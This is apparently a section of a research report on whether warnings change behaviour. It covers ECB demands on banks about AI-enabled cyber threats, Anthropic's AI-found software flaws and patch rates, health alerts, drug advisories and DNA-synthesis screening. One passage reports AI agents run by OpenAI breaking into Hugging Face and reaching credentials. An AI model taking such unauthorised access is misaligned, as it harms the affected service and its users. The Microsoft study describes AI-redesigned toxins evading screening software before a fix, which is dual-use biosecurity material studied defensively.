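Regulators passed the general warning on to banks, and differed mainly in how firmly they expected banks to respond. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, met banks in the spring. Its vice-president, Luis de Guindos, called on them to spend more on defences and patch promptly, according to CPO Magazine. He thought banks were unprepared partly because they did not know what the model could do. Few euro-area banks had been able to try the model, so the ECB invited an American bank that had been testing it to brief them. Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, warned that lack of access was no excuse for slow patching, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

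The ECB went further on 7 July. In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, its chief bank supervisor, Buch (2026), told banks' chief executives to submit an action plan by 31 October, which had to set out measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. In the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster, monitor their networks better and check their technology suppliers, starting with systems reachable from the internet. In the longer term, she wanted them to replace outdated systems and improve their ability to recover from an attack.

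Other central banks were less demanding. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* quotes Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said his approach was "not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring people together to share what they knew about weaknesses. Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve, spoke the same day about responsible use of AI and lighter rules for low-risk uses, and hardly warned of threats.

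| Sender | What it asked of banks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ECB, spring 2026 | Spend more on defences and patch promptly | None |
| ECB, 7 July | Write an action plan with resources and dates | 31 October, for the plan |
| Bank of England, 7 July | Share knowledge of weaknesses | None |
| Federal Reserve, 7 July | Adopt AI responsibly, with sound controls | None |

The ECB's 31 October deadline applied only to banks' plans for fixing their gaps, so a bank could meet it without patching any machines. The American Banker headline for Pape (2026), *ECB tells banks*, however, presented it as a deadline to "fix" the gaps. The ECB planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, although it could follow up individually with banks whose plans fell short. The demand was still firmer than an ordinary warning, because a bank has to keep dealing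 with its supervisor after the deadline.

Banks also had advice from other bodies. Buch's letter listed 13 of their publications, including some from agencies in Australia, Canada, Singapore and Britain. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, issued its own warning the same day. CNA says the warning described scenarios in which cyberattacks set off runs on companies or countries that people thought less secure.

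All this advice gave security teams little new to do. Buch wrote that the new models made existing risks materialise faster and on a larger scale, rather than creating entirely new ones. On 1 December she told the European Parliament that what banks needed to do had not really changed (Canepa and Lauer, 2026, *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*). Under the cost-loss rule, such warnings should have changed the behaviour only of banks whose estimated risk had been just below the threshold for acting.

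### What the ECB's deadline produced

A month after the deadline, the known result was a set of plans awaiting review. Buch said at the December hearing that the ECB would examine them and then share good practice with the banks. The plans don't show that banks patched faster in 2026, though they may lead to a good deal of patching in 2027.

Higher spending would be better evidence than a plan, though still indirect. Buch's letter asked boards to check whether they had enough money and staff for faster patching. A bank that hires ten more people may find flaws sooner but still wait for a quiet weekend to take its payment system offline and patch it. Its spending would then rise long before its patching records improved.

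Banks already use AI, including the most advanced models, to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator (Cyprus Mail, *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns*, 2026). This is a change in how some banks work, but the finding does not show whether the warnings caused it, since banks might have adopted a useful new tool anyway. Finding more weaknesses also helps only if the banks fix them.

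However, Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reports that 92% of the 108 banks in the ECB's yearly review had shortcomings in cybersecurity, the management of outside suppliers or controls on technology risk. The ECB published this in November, within three weeks of the deadline, so the banks can't have carried out much of their plans by then. The figure also covers three areas, so a bank may be included for a minor fault in only one. Still, it counts against the idea that banks have little to gain from warnings because they already protect themselves well.

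In the same review, the ECB imposed new requirements on 78 banks, about half as many as the year before. The drop could reflect improvement at the banks, but it could also reflect lighter supervision, since Buch had promised to adjust other supervisory work case by case so that banks could concentrate on AI threats. Those adjustments could extend to repairs that the ECB had previously requested in less urgent areas. If so, banks would be doing some of the faster patching in place of other work, as may happen when federal agencies rush to meet a deadline for listed flaws.

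One of those adjustments delayed a possible source of evidence. Banks normally answer an annual ECB questionnaire on technology risk in September, but the ECB moved the 2026 round to February 2027 to free up staff. The ECB could then compare the answers with those from 2025. Because banks report their own performance to their supervisor, the comparison would be more convincing if outside scans showed the same change.

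Comparing banks that received the ECB's letter with slightly smaller banks that did not would better test the deadline's effect. The ECB sent the letter only to banks it supervises directly, which are mostly the largest. Slightly smaller banks heard the same general warnings but did not have to submit a plan. If patching sped up after 7 July at the larger banks but not at the smaller ones, the deadline would be a likely cause. Only a few dozen banks would be close enough in size for a fair comparison, so the test could detect a large effect but not a small one.

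Pape notes that the ECB's demand covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, whose parent companies answer to American regulators. Researchers could also compare patching at each of these units with patching elsewhere in the same company. But a bank that uses the same software everywhere would probably patch it everywhere at once. The comparison would then show no difference, even if the ECB's letter had sped up patching throughout the company.

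### What software maintainers did with specific reports

The best counts from 2026 come from Anthropic's own search of open-source software. Its models produce candidate flaws, and outside security firms check some of them and report the real ones to the volunteers or companies that maintain the software. Other reports go straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Each report is a specific warning to a supplier, like the NSA's warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue.

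Anthropic's disclosure page gave the first totals on 22 May (wording preserved in Openwall, 2026). The company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws. By 2 November, the totals had risen to 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The table combines the November page with the fuller May figures from The Decoder, and its percentages are shares of the flaws reported to maintainers.

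| Step | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Models produced a candidate flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed it | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed it | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Maintainers released a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the November figures cover more of Anthropic's models. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic also removed many duplicate reports and some reports it had withdrawn from the November totals. The numbers of flaws reported and acknowledged were therefore lower than in October.

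Anthropic's reports got far more attention than the warnings in the controlled trials. Website owners opened fewer than 6% of the reports in the 2016 campaign by Stock and colleagues, whereas maintainers had acknowledged 91% of Anthropic's by May. Maintainers expect reports of flaws and usually have a set way of receiving them, and many had probably heard of Anthropic. The main obstacle was now the work that followed a warning, rather than getting people to read it. The later fall in acknowledgements to 71% suggests that some maintainers were struggling even to reply.

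A large share of the flaws never reached maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports of flaws confirmed this way. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says many others were real flaws that it and its partners lacked the capacity to report. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed most of the candidate flaws either. In May, 21,119 were still unreviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

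The headline figures therefore overstated how many flaws anyone could act on. The Hacker News reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, including 6,202 in open-source projects. Outside firms checked a sample and confirmed that 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. The Decoder accordingly reports Anthropic's own estimate as close to 3,900 real flaws of that severity in open-source software.

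### Why an early count of patches is too low

The 6% figure from May is a poor guide to how many of those flaws maintainers would eventually fix, because many of the reports were new. Suppose Anthropic had reported 100 flaws a week for ten weeks, and maintainers had patched each one exactly eight weeks later. At the end of the tenth week, they would have patched only the flaws from the first two weeks, which is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, even though they would eventually patch them all.

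According to Anthropic's May update, people who find a flaw conventionally give software makers about 90 days before publishing the details. On 22 May, only 45 days had passed since the programme's announcement, so most reports were still within that period. Some maintainers had also fixed flaws without publishing a notice, and Anthropic may not have known about all of these fixes.

Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 most severe flaws by then, or 14%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. That leaves 22 patches among the other 1,066 reports, or 2%. Maintainers may have dealt with the most severe flaws first, or they may have had longer to work on them, because Anthropic gives severe flaws priority when it sends reports.

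eWeek adds that a severe flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, which is hard to square with a rate of 14% unless most of the reports were less than two weeks old. The more likely explanation is that the average covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

By November the delay explained much less. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them after more than five months. The true share is probably lower, since some patches were surely for later reports, but it could be somewhat higher if many of the 1,596 were duplicates that Anthropic has since stopped counting. Either way, most of the first reports had probably not led to a patch well after the usual 90 days had passed.

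Meanwhile, the backlog of flaws that maintainers knew about but had not patched grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500 between the two counts. On average, about 149 more flaws were reported each week, and maintainers patched about 23. At 23 patches a week, clearing the backlog would take almost four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because some reports don't need a patch. Anthropic warns that the 3,225 it sent directly to maintainers may include false positives, and some real flaws are in code that attackers can't normally reach. But maintainers seem short of time. eWeek says some asked Anthropic to slow down. The average project had received between seven and eight reports by November. If each took two weeks, a maintainer who handled them one at a time would need about 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90-day window.

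In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data seemed "fishy". He was suspicious of the low patch count and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details. The ordinary delay between reporting a flaw and patching it partly explains the low count. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended. For the others, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each report so anyone can later check that the company has not altered it. Outsiders can now verify some individual flaws, but the total number of patches is still Anthropic's own count.

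After a maintainer releases a patch, everyone who uses the software still has to install it, and Anthropic says its count does not show how many people have done so. Qualys's records from before 2026 suggest that even security-conscious organisations leave many machines unpatched for weeks. The 629 patches are therefore evidence that suppliers responded to specific reports, but they do not show how much safer, if at all, hospitals, banks or shops became.

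### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which then gave outsiders more specific information than the spring's warnings had. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with public models, so people who had downloaded them had little reason to replace their copies. But the agents had reached some credentials, so users with an access key could reasonably have replaced it as a precaution, which takes a few minutes.

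Hugging Face could measure that response from its own records by comparing how many users replaced their keys in the days before and after the disclosure, leaving out later replacements it had forced by cancelling the old keys. A sharp rise in voluntary replacements would show that users had acted on the notice, but not that any stolen key had been about to be misused.

The break-in also makes later changes in behaviour harder to interpret. A bank that sped up its patching in August might have been responding to the ECB's letter, to news of a real attack by AI agents, or to both. The letter went out only days before the attack, so the dates alone don't show which one prompted the change.

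### Separating the warnings from everything else

The patches to open-source software are the easiest of these responses to explain, because most of the flaws were presumably unknown until Anthropic's models found them. Maintainers could hardly have fixed them on purpose without a report. In the 2016 notification trial, owners who received no warning fixed 2.2% of similar, site-specific flaws within a month. If maintainers would have fixed the same share of the 5,087 flaws by chance, the reports account for about 520 of the 629 patches. This estimate is rough because the software and period differ from the trial's, and other people with AI tools might have found some of the same flaws.

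Those 520 patches would be a result of the reports, not of the general warning on 7 April. Anthropic could have sent the same reports without any announcement. The publicity may have encouraged maintainers to take the reports seriously, but it probably also led other people trying out AI tools to send them more. Anthropic says maintainers are receiving more reports overall.

The main patching records can't show whether the general warning led system owners to patch faster, because the data that Qualys and Verizon collected run only to the end of 2025. The British government's latest survey of businesses also ended in December 2025, so it can serve as a baseline for budgets and practices but can't show any change after April 2026.

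When figures for 2026 arrive, a rise in the number of patches installed would not be enough to show that the warning changed what defenders did. Anthropic's models added to the supply of both known flaws and patches, so owners would have more to install even if nobody had heard the warning. The share of flaws fixed within a month could fall at the same time, much as the weekly rate did in Qualys's earlier records, which might make the warning appear to have backfired.

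Older flaws would provide a cleaner measure of the warning's effect. One example would be a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in January 2026 and that had no connection to any AI model. Nothing about the flaw or its patch changed on 7 April, so if owners who still had not installed the patch began to do so faster that week, the general warning is a plausible reason. Researchers should compare them with owners who had left a similar flaw unpatched for the same length of time in April 2025, because the systems still unpatched after three months are usually the hardest to patch.

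Even a modest effect would be visible in records as large as Qualys's. At the pace Tenable reports for Windows flaws, owners fix about 44% of the remaining cases in 30 days. If the warning made them a tenth faster, they would fix about 47%, a difference that is easy to detect across millions of machines. Ruling out other causes is harder. The best period for that is the two months between the announcement and 10 June, when CISA replaced its patching rules for federal agencies. In later months, the warning's effect would be mixed with those of the new deadlines, the ECB's letter and the events at Hugging Face.

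Attacks are also a poor measure of whether the warnings worked, because they began increasing long before Mythos Preview. Buch said in December that attacks on euro-area banks had become clearly more numerous over the previous year, and faster and more intense. Christodoulos Patsalides, the governor of Cyprus's central bank, counted about 800 publicly known attacks worldwide in 2025 that had a political dimension or hit critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022. The euro area had nearly 200, a sixfold increase, according to Cyprus Mail.

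CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports, citing an ECB review, that malicious acts accounted for a fairly small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most of these did little damage. About a fifth of the incidents began at an outside supplier. The Cypriot newspaper Politis puts supplier-related incidents at about 40% of the disruptions that banks must report under EU rules, which may reflect a broader definition.

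The limited damage could mean that banks' defences worked, that few attackers had access to capable models, or that the most serious attacks were not yet known. Each of these could be true even if banks had changed nothing after April. To credit the warnings, the ECB would need to show that the banks that patched fastest after its letter suffered less from the same kinds of attack than similar banks that patched more slowly. It would also need to show that the faster banks were not doing better before the letter.

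## Trials and records of health alerts to clinicians and laboratories

Doctors and laboratories also receive official warnings about outbreaks, unsafe drugs and possible biological attacks. A randomised trial tested how best to deliver such messages, but it measured what people remembered, not what they did. The best records of how health professionals act on warnings are about drug side effects, and there is hardly any evidence on warnings of deliberate attacks.

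### How an alert reaches a doctor

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sends urgent warnings through its Health Alert Network. The network's message types include Health Alerts for the most important news, Health Advisories for important information and Health Updates for later developments (CDC, *Health Alert Network (HAN)*). According to Colorado's health department (CDPHE, 2018), state and local officials can also start messages, and an alert calls for immediate action or attention.

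Health alerts reach clinicians through a relay, which the Minnesota Department of Health describes as three "bounces": CDC or the state writes to local and tribal health departments, these write to hospitals and clinics, and each hospital or clinic passes the message to its doctors and nurses. Each level can add local details or fail to pass the message on. If four in five messages get through each step, only about half would reach clinicians, and clinicians might not read all of those.

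CDC says the network reaches more than a million people directly or indirectly, but that figure doesn't show how many of them read the messages. After an unnamed "national event" in the network's early years, CDC asked states which alerts they had issued in response. States could answer that without knowing whether doctors had changed what they did.

### What clinicians remember

The REACH trial, reported in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effectiveness of Traditional and Mobile Public Health Communications* (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2016), ran in Seattle, Spokane and Montana between 2009 and 2012. Researchers randomly assigned 848 doctors, pharmacists, nurse practitioners, physician's assistants and vets to receive public health messages by email, fax or text, or none. Over 6 to 12 months, each site sent three or four messages about real events, such as salmonella and Rocky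 Mountain spotted fever. Interviewers phoned everyone five to ten days after each message and asked what they remembered.

| Group | Remembered the topic, all messages | Remembered the topic, leaving out known delivery problems |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| Fax | 37.9% | 48.3% |
| Text | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| No message | 3.1% | – |

The messages raised recall by 34 to 42 percentage points. Faxes that arrived worked as well as emails, but more faxes failed to arrive. Texts were limited to 160 characters and a link. Providers who opened the link in any of the messages were much more likely to remember the topic, perhaps because they were already more interested in it.

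These rates are probably higher than they would be among ordinary clinicians. In the county that includes Seattle, only about 7% of eligible providers enrolled, and those who did soon learned that someone would phone to ask about the messages. On the other hand, none of the messages was an emergency alert, and some had little to do with the recipient's work, such as guidelines on opioid doses for people that were sent to vets.

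Recall is also a poor measure of action. A doctor may remember a message about salmonella but see no patient with symptoms of it, or forget the message but still order the right test because the hospital has added it to the standard list. A laboratory can change its routine for every doctor it serves, just as a software supplier can protect users who never read a warning.

### More messages, less recall

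The Seattle part of the trial also provides a rare measurement of alert fatigue. Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, counted the other messages that the local health department had emailed to each provider around the same time. Each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering the study's message by 41%. For a provider with a 50% chance of remembering it, one more message per week would lower that chance to 37%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 47%.

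The researchers did not control how many other messages providers received. Only 125 of the 528 subscribed to the department's email lists, and subscribers may differ from the rest. Their count of messages also left out those from employers, professional bodies and national agencies.

Even if the effect is real, sending fewer messages is not always better. If a provider has a 50% chance of remembering a single message in a week and a 37% chance of remembering each of two, the second message raises the average number remembered from 0.5 to 0.74. It does harm only if it matters much less than the first.

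### From memory to tests

Revere, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Communications with Health Care Providers*, looked for evidence on the systems that agencies use to warn clinicians. They found 25 systems, nine of which had a reported evaluation. Only two of those evaluations included enough detail about their methods.

One of the two evaluations concerned an outbreak of Q fever, a bacterial infection that people usually catch from farm animals. Health officials faxed doctors twice, asking them to send blood samples from patients who had matching symptoms and a link to the affected area. Laboratory records showed significantly more patients tested after the faxes than in the same two weeks a year earlier. This is evidence that doctors acted on the faxes, but there had been no outbreak a year earlier, so more people would have been ill this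 time and doctors might have tested more of them anyway. The other evaluation compared pop-up messages in electronic records with doctors' orders and concluded that the messages had changed behaviour, but did not show how it reached that conclusion.

### The request to subtype influenza

By 16 January 2025, H5N1 bird flu was spreading among American poultry and dairy cows, and 67 people had caught an H5 virus since 2022. Most hospital tests can identify influenza A but can't distinguish H5N1 from the seasonal strains. That day, CDC's *Accelerated Subtyping of Influenza A in Hospitalized Patients* (2025) asked hospitals to run a second test, called subtyping, on every patient with influenza A, ideally within 24 hours of admission. Laboratories can count these tests. If the virus matched neither seasonal subtype, the laboratory was to send the sample to a public health laboratory within another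 24 hours. Clinicians were to ask patients about contact with animals, isolate suspected cases and begin antiviral treatment without waiting for results.

Some health departments passed CDC's request to laboratories quickly. Montana and Los Angeles County did so the day after CDC's advisory (Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services, 2025, *Influenza A HAN*; Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, 2025, *Accelerated Subtyping of Influenza A in Hospitalized Patients*). In North Carolina, the state laboratory's director sent his memo on 23 January, a week after the advisory (Shone, 2025, *Guidance for Accelerated Subtyping of Influenza A in Hospitalized Patients*).

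The best record of what laboratories did comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which treats more than seven million people a year. In *Activating laboratory surveillance response to the threat of H5N1 influenza in the Veterans Health Administration*, Lucero-Obusan, Chung and colleagues (2026) counted 40,406 cases of influenza A between April 2024 and May 2025. Local laboratories had subtyped 12.5% of them. This figure shows how far normal practice was from what CDC wanted, but it isn't a compliance rate, because it includes patients who were never hospitalized and many months before CDC's request.

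The organisation's public health office also made a much more specific request. It asked local laboratories to send a central laboratory influenza A samples from patients in counties with known H5N1 cases if the subtype had not been identified. It asked once for each sample and received 283 of 1,067 (26.5%). Some laboratories had already thrown the sample away. The requests came from within the laboratories' own organisation and named the sample, so trust and relevance should have been less of a problem than in the website trials.

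Results were also slow to arrive. Samples took a median of seven days to reach the central laboratory, which took a median of six days to produce a result. A result that arrives after nearly two weeks can help investigators trace an outbreak, but it is too late to help clinicians decide whether to isolate a patient on the day of admission.

About three-quarters of the main laboratories at the veterans' medical centres had reported subtype results in the previous year, from their own tests or from a commercial laboratory, but only 44% of those at the smallest centres had. Many could therefore subtype influenza but did not do it routinely. Lucero-Obusan and colleagues recommend making the second test, for subtype, automatic where possible, though they think subtyping every sample would have overwhelmed the clinical laboratories.

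The central laboratory received samples from 184 hospital patients, 141 of them after the January requests. These counts don't show whether the requests had an effect, because influenza usually peaks in winter and the number would have risen anyway. A better measure would be the share of hospital patients whose virus a laboratory subtyped within 24 hours, before and after 16 January, at centres that already had the test.

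Figures from Seattle have the same weakness. The University of Washington's hospital system introduced its own H5 test on 6 February 2025. Bacsik, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of H5 influenza virus subtyping RT-qPCR assay*, report 150 orders and no positive results in the first 12 weeks. Without knowing how many patients qualified for the test, we can't tell whether 150 orders reflect good or poor compliance.

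Patchy subtyping can have causes other than ignored advice. In England in 2023–24, before CDC's request, 86 hospital trusts reported influenza A in critical care, but only 28 of them reported any subtypes (Wolmuth-Gordon, Elgohari and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating influenza A subtype ratios among critical care admissions in England*).

### Warnings about drugs

Drug regulators warn doctors about newly discovered side effects, and prescription records show what doctors prescribe afterwards. Researchers can therefore study hundreds of thousands of decisions without asking doctors to recall the warning. They usually project the trend in prescriptions from before the warning and compare it with what happened. The better studies also subtract the change in prescriptions for a similar drug that had no warning, or for the same drug at another time.

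*Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to warnings that regulators in Australia, Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States issued between 2009 and 2015. On average, prescribing fell across the population, according to the University of Sydney's *International study reveals how drug safety advisories affect prescribing* (2022).

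Effects vary widely around the average. A 2012 review by Dusetzina et al. covered 49 studies of warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. The federal agency that helped fund the review titled its summary *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes in prescribing*. Warnings about a single named drug led to particularly large falls in its use, and doctors were more willing to avoid starting a patient on a drug than to stop a drug the patient was already taking.

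The review's most useful result is that when warnings asked doctors to keep prescribing a drug but monitor patients more closely, for instance with laboratory tests, doctors generally prescribed less of it and increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Unlike prescribing less, monitoring takes extra time at every visit. Most biosecurity warnings also ask for extra work, such as more questions, tests and samples, so their effect is probably smaller than the fall in prescribing suggests.

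More recent studies of single drugs show how much the rules accompanying an alert matter. Fast-acting fentanyl is a powerful opioid for sudden pain in cancer patients, but Spanish doctors also prescribed it for other pain. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022 in the province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife* reports a limited effect in the year after the first alert. Consumption fell immediately and substantially when the authorities introduced stricter measures in April 2019 and July 2021.

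Valencia's records lead to a similar conclusion. According to *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl on Prescription Trends*, the national warning had little or no effect on prescriptions of immediate-release fentanyl for pain not caused by cancer. A regional scheme that made these prescriptions harder to write reduced them steadily, but they began to rise again soon after it ended.

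Some warnings also change behaviour less selectively than intended. In July 2011, regulators in Australia and Britain linked pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, to bladder cancer. The Australian regulator said that men were at greater risk, and the British one urged care with elderly patients. Kemp-Casey, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, found that prescribing fell overall but not selectively in the groups the regulators had named.

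Warnings can do serious harm. After the FDA issued warnings about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, its use fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* suggests that this decline may have harmed public health, presumably because some people went on smoking.

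The most disputed case is the FDA's warning that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, which was meant to make doctors monitor these patients more closely. In a 2024 review, Soumerai, Koppel, Naci and colleagues found only one study of whether doctors had done so, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The studies they reviewed found less treatment for depression and more suicides. A sender who measured only the fall in prescriptions would have judged the warning a success. Soumerai recommended that the FDA consider downgrading or removing the warnings, in a statement quoted by Patient Care Online (2024). None of the studies was a randomised trial, and suicide has many causes, although the reviewers say that trends in other likely causes did not fit the pattern.

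Even so, weaker study methods tend to make warnings look more effective than they are. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England Following a Direct Healthcare Professional Communication on Mirabegron* notes that simple before-and-after studies may overstate effects because they ignore existing trends. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of alerts that appear while a doctor is prescribing, found that prescribing improved in 8 of 13 randomised trials (62%), but in 50 of 56 studies that compared one period with another (89%). Only two of the 13 trials reported that patients did better, and ten did not report on patient outcomes. *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes and the Targeted Population*, by de Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025), found that letters sent directly to health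 professionals had a mixed impact.

### The missed Ebola patient in Dallas

On 28 July and 1 August 2014, as Ebola spread in West Africa, CDC sent advisories through the Health Alert Network telling American clinicians to ask patients with a fever where they had travelled. Late on 25 September, Thomas Eric Duncan, who had flown from Liberia five days earlier, came to the emergency department of Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas with a fever. A nurse asked about travel and recorded that he had come from Africa. The hospital sent him home with antibiotics.

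He returned by ambulance on 28 September, and tests confirmed Ebola two days later. He died on 8 October. Two nurses who had cared for him caught the disease and recovered.

The hospital first said that a flaw in its electronic record system had kept the doctor from seeing the travel history, then corrected itself and said that the doctor could have seen it. Either way, staff took the first step CDC had requested by asking about travel, but the answer did not affect the decision that followed. The case would have counted as a success in a tally of patients asked about travel. One case can't show how often this happened, since nobody hears about the hospitals that asked, isolated a feverish traveller and found malaria.

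### Alarms from the air

The US Department of Homeland Security launched BioWatch in 2003 to detect a biological attack before anyone fell ill. Its devices draw air through filters in more than 30 cities, and laboratories test the filters for genetic traces of a few dangerous microbes. By 2014 the laboratories had reported about 150 positive results. GAO reported that none came from an attack. Some of the microbes live naturally in soil or animals, and some have harmless relatives that look similar in a test.

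Local and federal officials generally responded to a positive result by holding a conference call, ordering more tests and checking hospitals for unusual illness. They did not evacuate cities or hand out antibiotics to the public. This response looks sensible under the cost-loss rule. None of the 150 alarms came from an attack, so the chance that an alarm signals one is probably below about 2%. At that risk, more tests cost little enough to be worthwhile, while treating a whole city might not be.

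Officials might respond the same way to a real attack. Antibiotics work best against anthrax before symptoms appear, and BioWatch can take more than a day to produce its first result. Another day of checks could lead to many deaths. It is unclear from the record whether years of harmless alarms made officials slower, because no real attack has tested their response.

GAO also examined the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which combines information from many federal agencies to spot biological threats early. In 2015 GAO reported that many of these agencies found little new in the centre's products. Such products may help an official understand an outbreak, but they give someone already following it no new reason to act.

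### How well these cases stand in for an attack

When someone sent anthrax through the post in the United States in 2001, clinicians recognised the first cases of inhalation anthrax. An alert doctor can therefore detect a deliberate release, but nobody compared doctors who had received a warning with those who had not.

Natural outbreaks are a fair guide to the practical parts of the response to an attack. A message about an attack would pass through the same three steps, and a laboratory that takes 13 days to subtype influenza is unlikely to identify a rarer microbe in one day. Natural outbreaks are a weaker guide to clinicians' motivation. News of a confirmed attack would probably frighten clinicians into testing far more people than they did after CDC's influenza request, including many with no plausible exposure. A warning that an attack had become more likely, with no patients and no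 named microbe, might have less effect than the influenza request.

Drug warnings differ from both because doctors see the drugs and the patients every week. A warning about an attack may concern a disease the doctor will never see, so false positives are a much larger problem. Suppose a general warning led hospitals to test 100,000 more patients a year for a rare microbe, with a test that wrongly flags one healthy patient in 1,000. They would get about 100 false alarms and perhaps no real cases. If the warning were limited to a city with 1% of those patients, hospitals would run 1,000 tests and expect one false alarm, which a second laboratory could check the same day.

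## Whether DNA suppliers change their screening when warned

A company that makes DNA to order can act on a warning more easily than a doctor who has to look for a rare microbe among thousands of patients who almost certainly don't have it. Each order comes with a sequence and a customer, and the company can refuse to ship it. In the best-documented case, makers of screening software fixed a weakness after researchers told them about it privately. The fix could help only suppliers that installed it, and some suppliers don't screen at all.

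### What suppliers check

DNA suppliers screen orders in two steps. Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags matches above a set threshold. Staff then investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence, according to Gammack, an executive of a DNA supplier, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the second step matters because the risk depends on who is ordering and why, as well as on what they order. A virology laboratory at a known university may have a good reason to order part of a virus, while a new company that gives no purpose may not.

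Private organisations first wrote screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now keeps a list of screening products in *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Because several suppliers can use the same product, one software maker can improve screening at many companies at once.

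For most of the industry's history, DNA suppliers have decided for themselves how strictly to screen orders. Many follow a shared protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members hold most of the world market. The protocol draws on voluntary guidance from the US health department, HHS.

How strict screening is depends partly on what counts as dangerous. The US standards agency, NIST, sent makers of screening software a set of sequences without saying which were harmful (*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*). Every tool flagged more than 95% of the harmful sequences and classified more than 97% of the whole set correctly. When the tools disagreed, usually only one differed from the rest, either because its makers defined a "sequence of concern" differently or because it compared sequences differently. The test covered the software's basic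 screening, not what a supplier's staff do after the software flags a sequence.

### A private warning about AI-designed proteins

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that freely available AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software would miss them. He and colleagues tested this in a computer simulation. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the AI produced more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the software did not consistently catch them.

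The researchers told the government early. At a workshop in October 2023, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, suggested that they should probably not distribute their paper (The Tech, 2025). They then spent ten months working confidentially on a fix with software makers and suppliers, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, followed in December 2024. *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

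According to Microsoft, most of the redesigned toxins might have evaded screening before the fix. WBHM reported that the software missed only a small fraction of the variants afterwards. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a harder test of four patched tools. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after another upgrade.

That is a large improvement in detection, but it is harder to judge how much it reduces the danger. As the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Some of the variants the software missed may have been harmless.

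The warning probably caused most of the repair, because the people who could fix the problem presumably did not know about it, as with the site-specific flaws in the 2016 website trial. Another team might have found the same weakness later, in which case the warning made the fix happen sooner.

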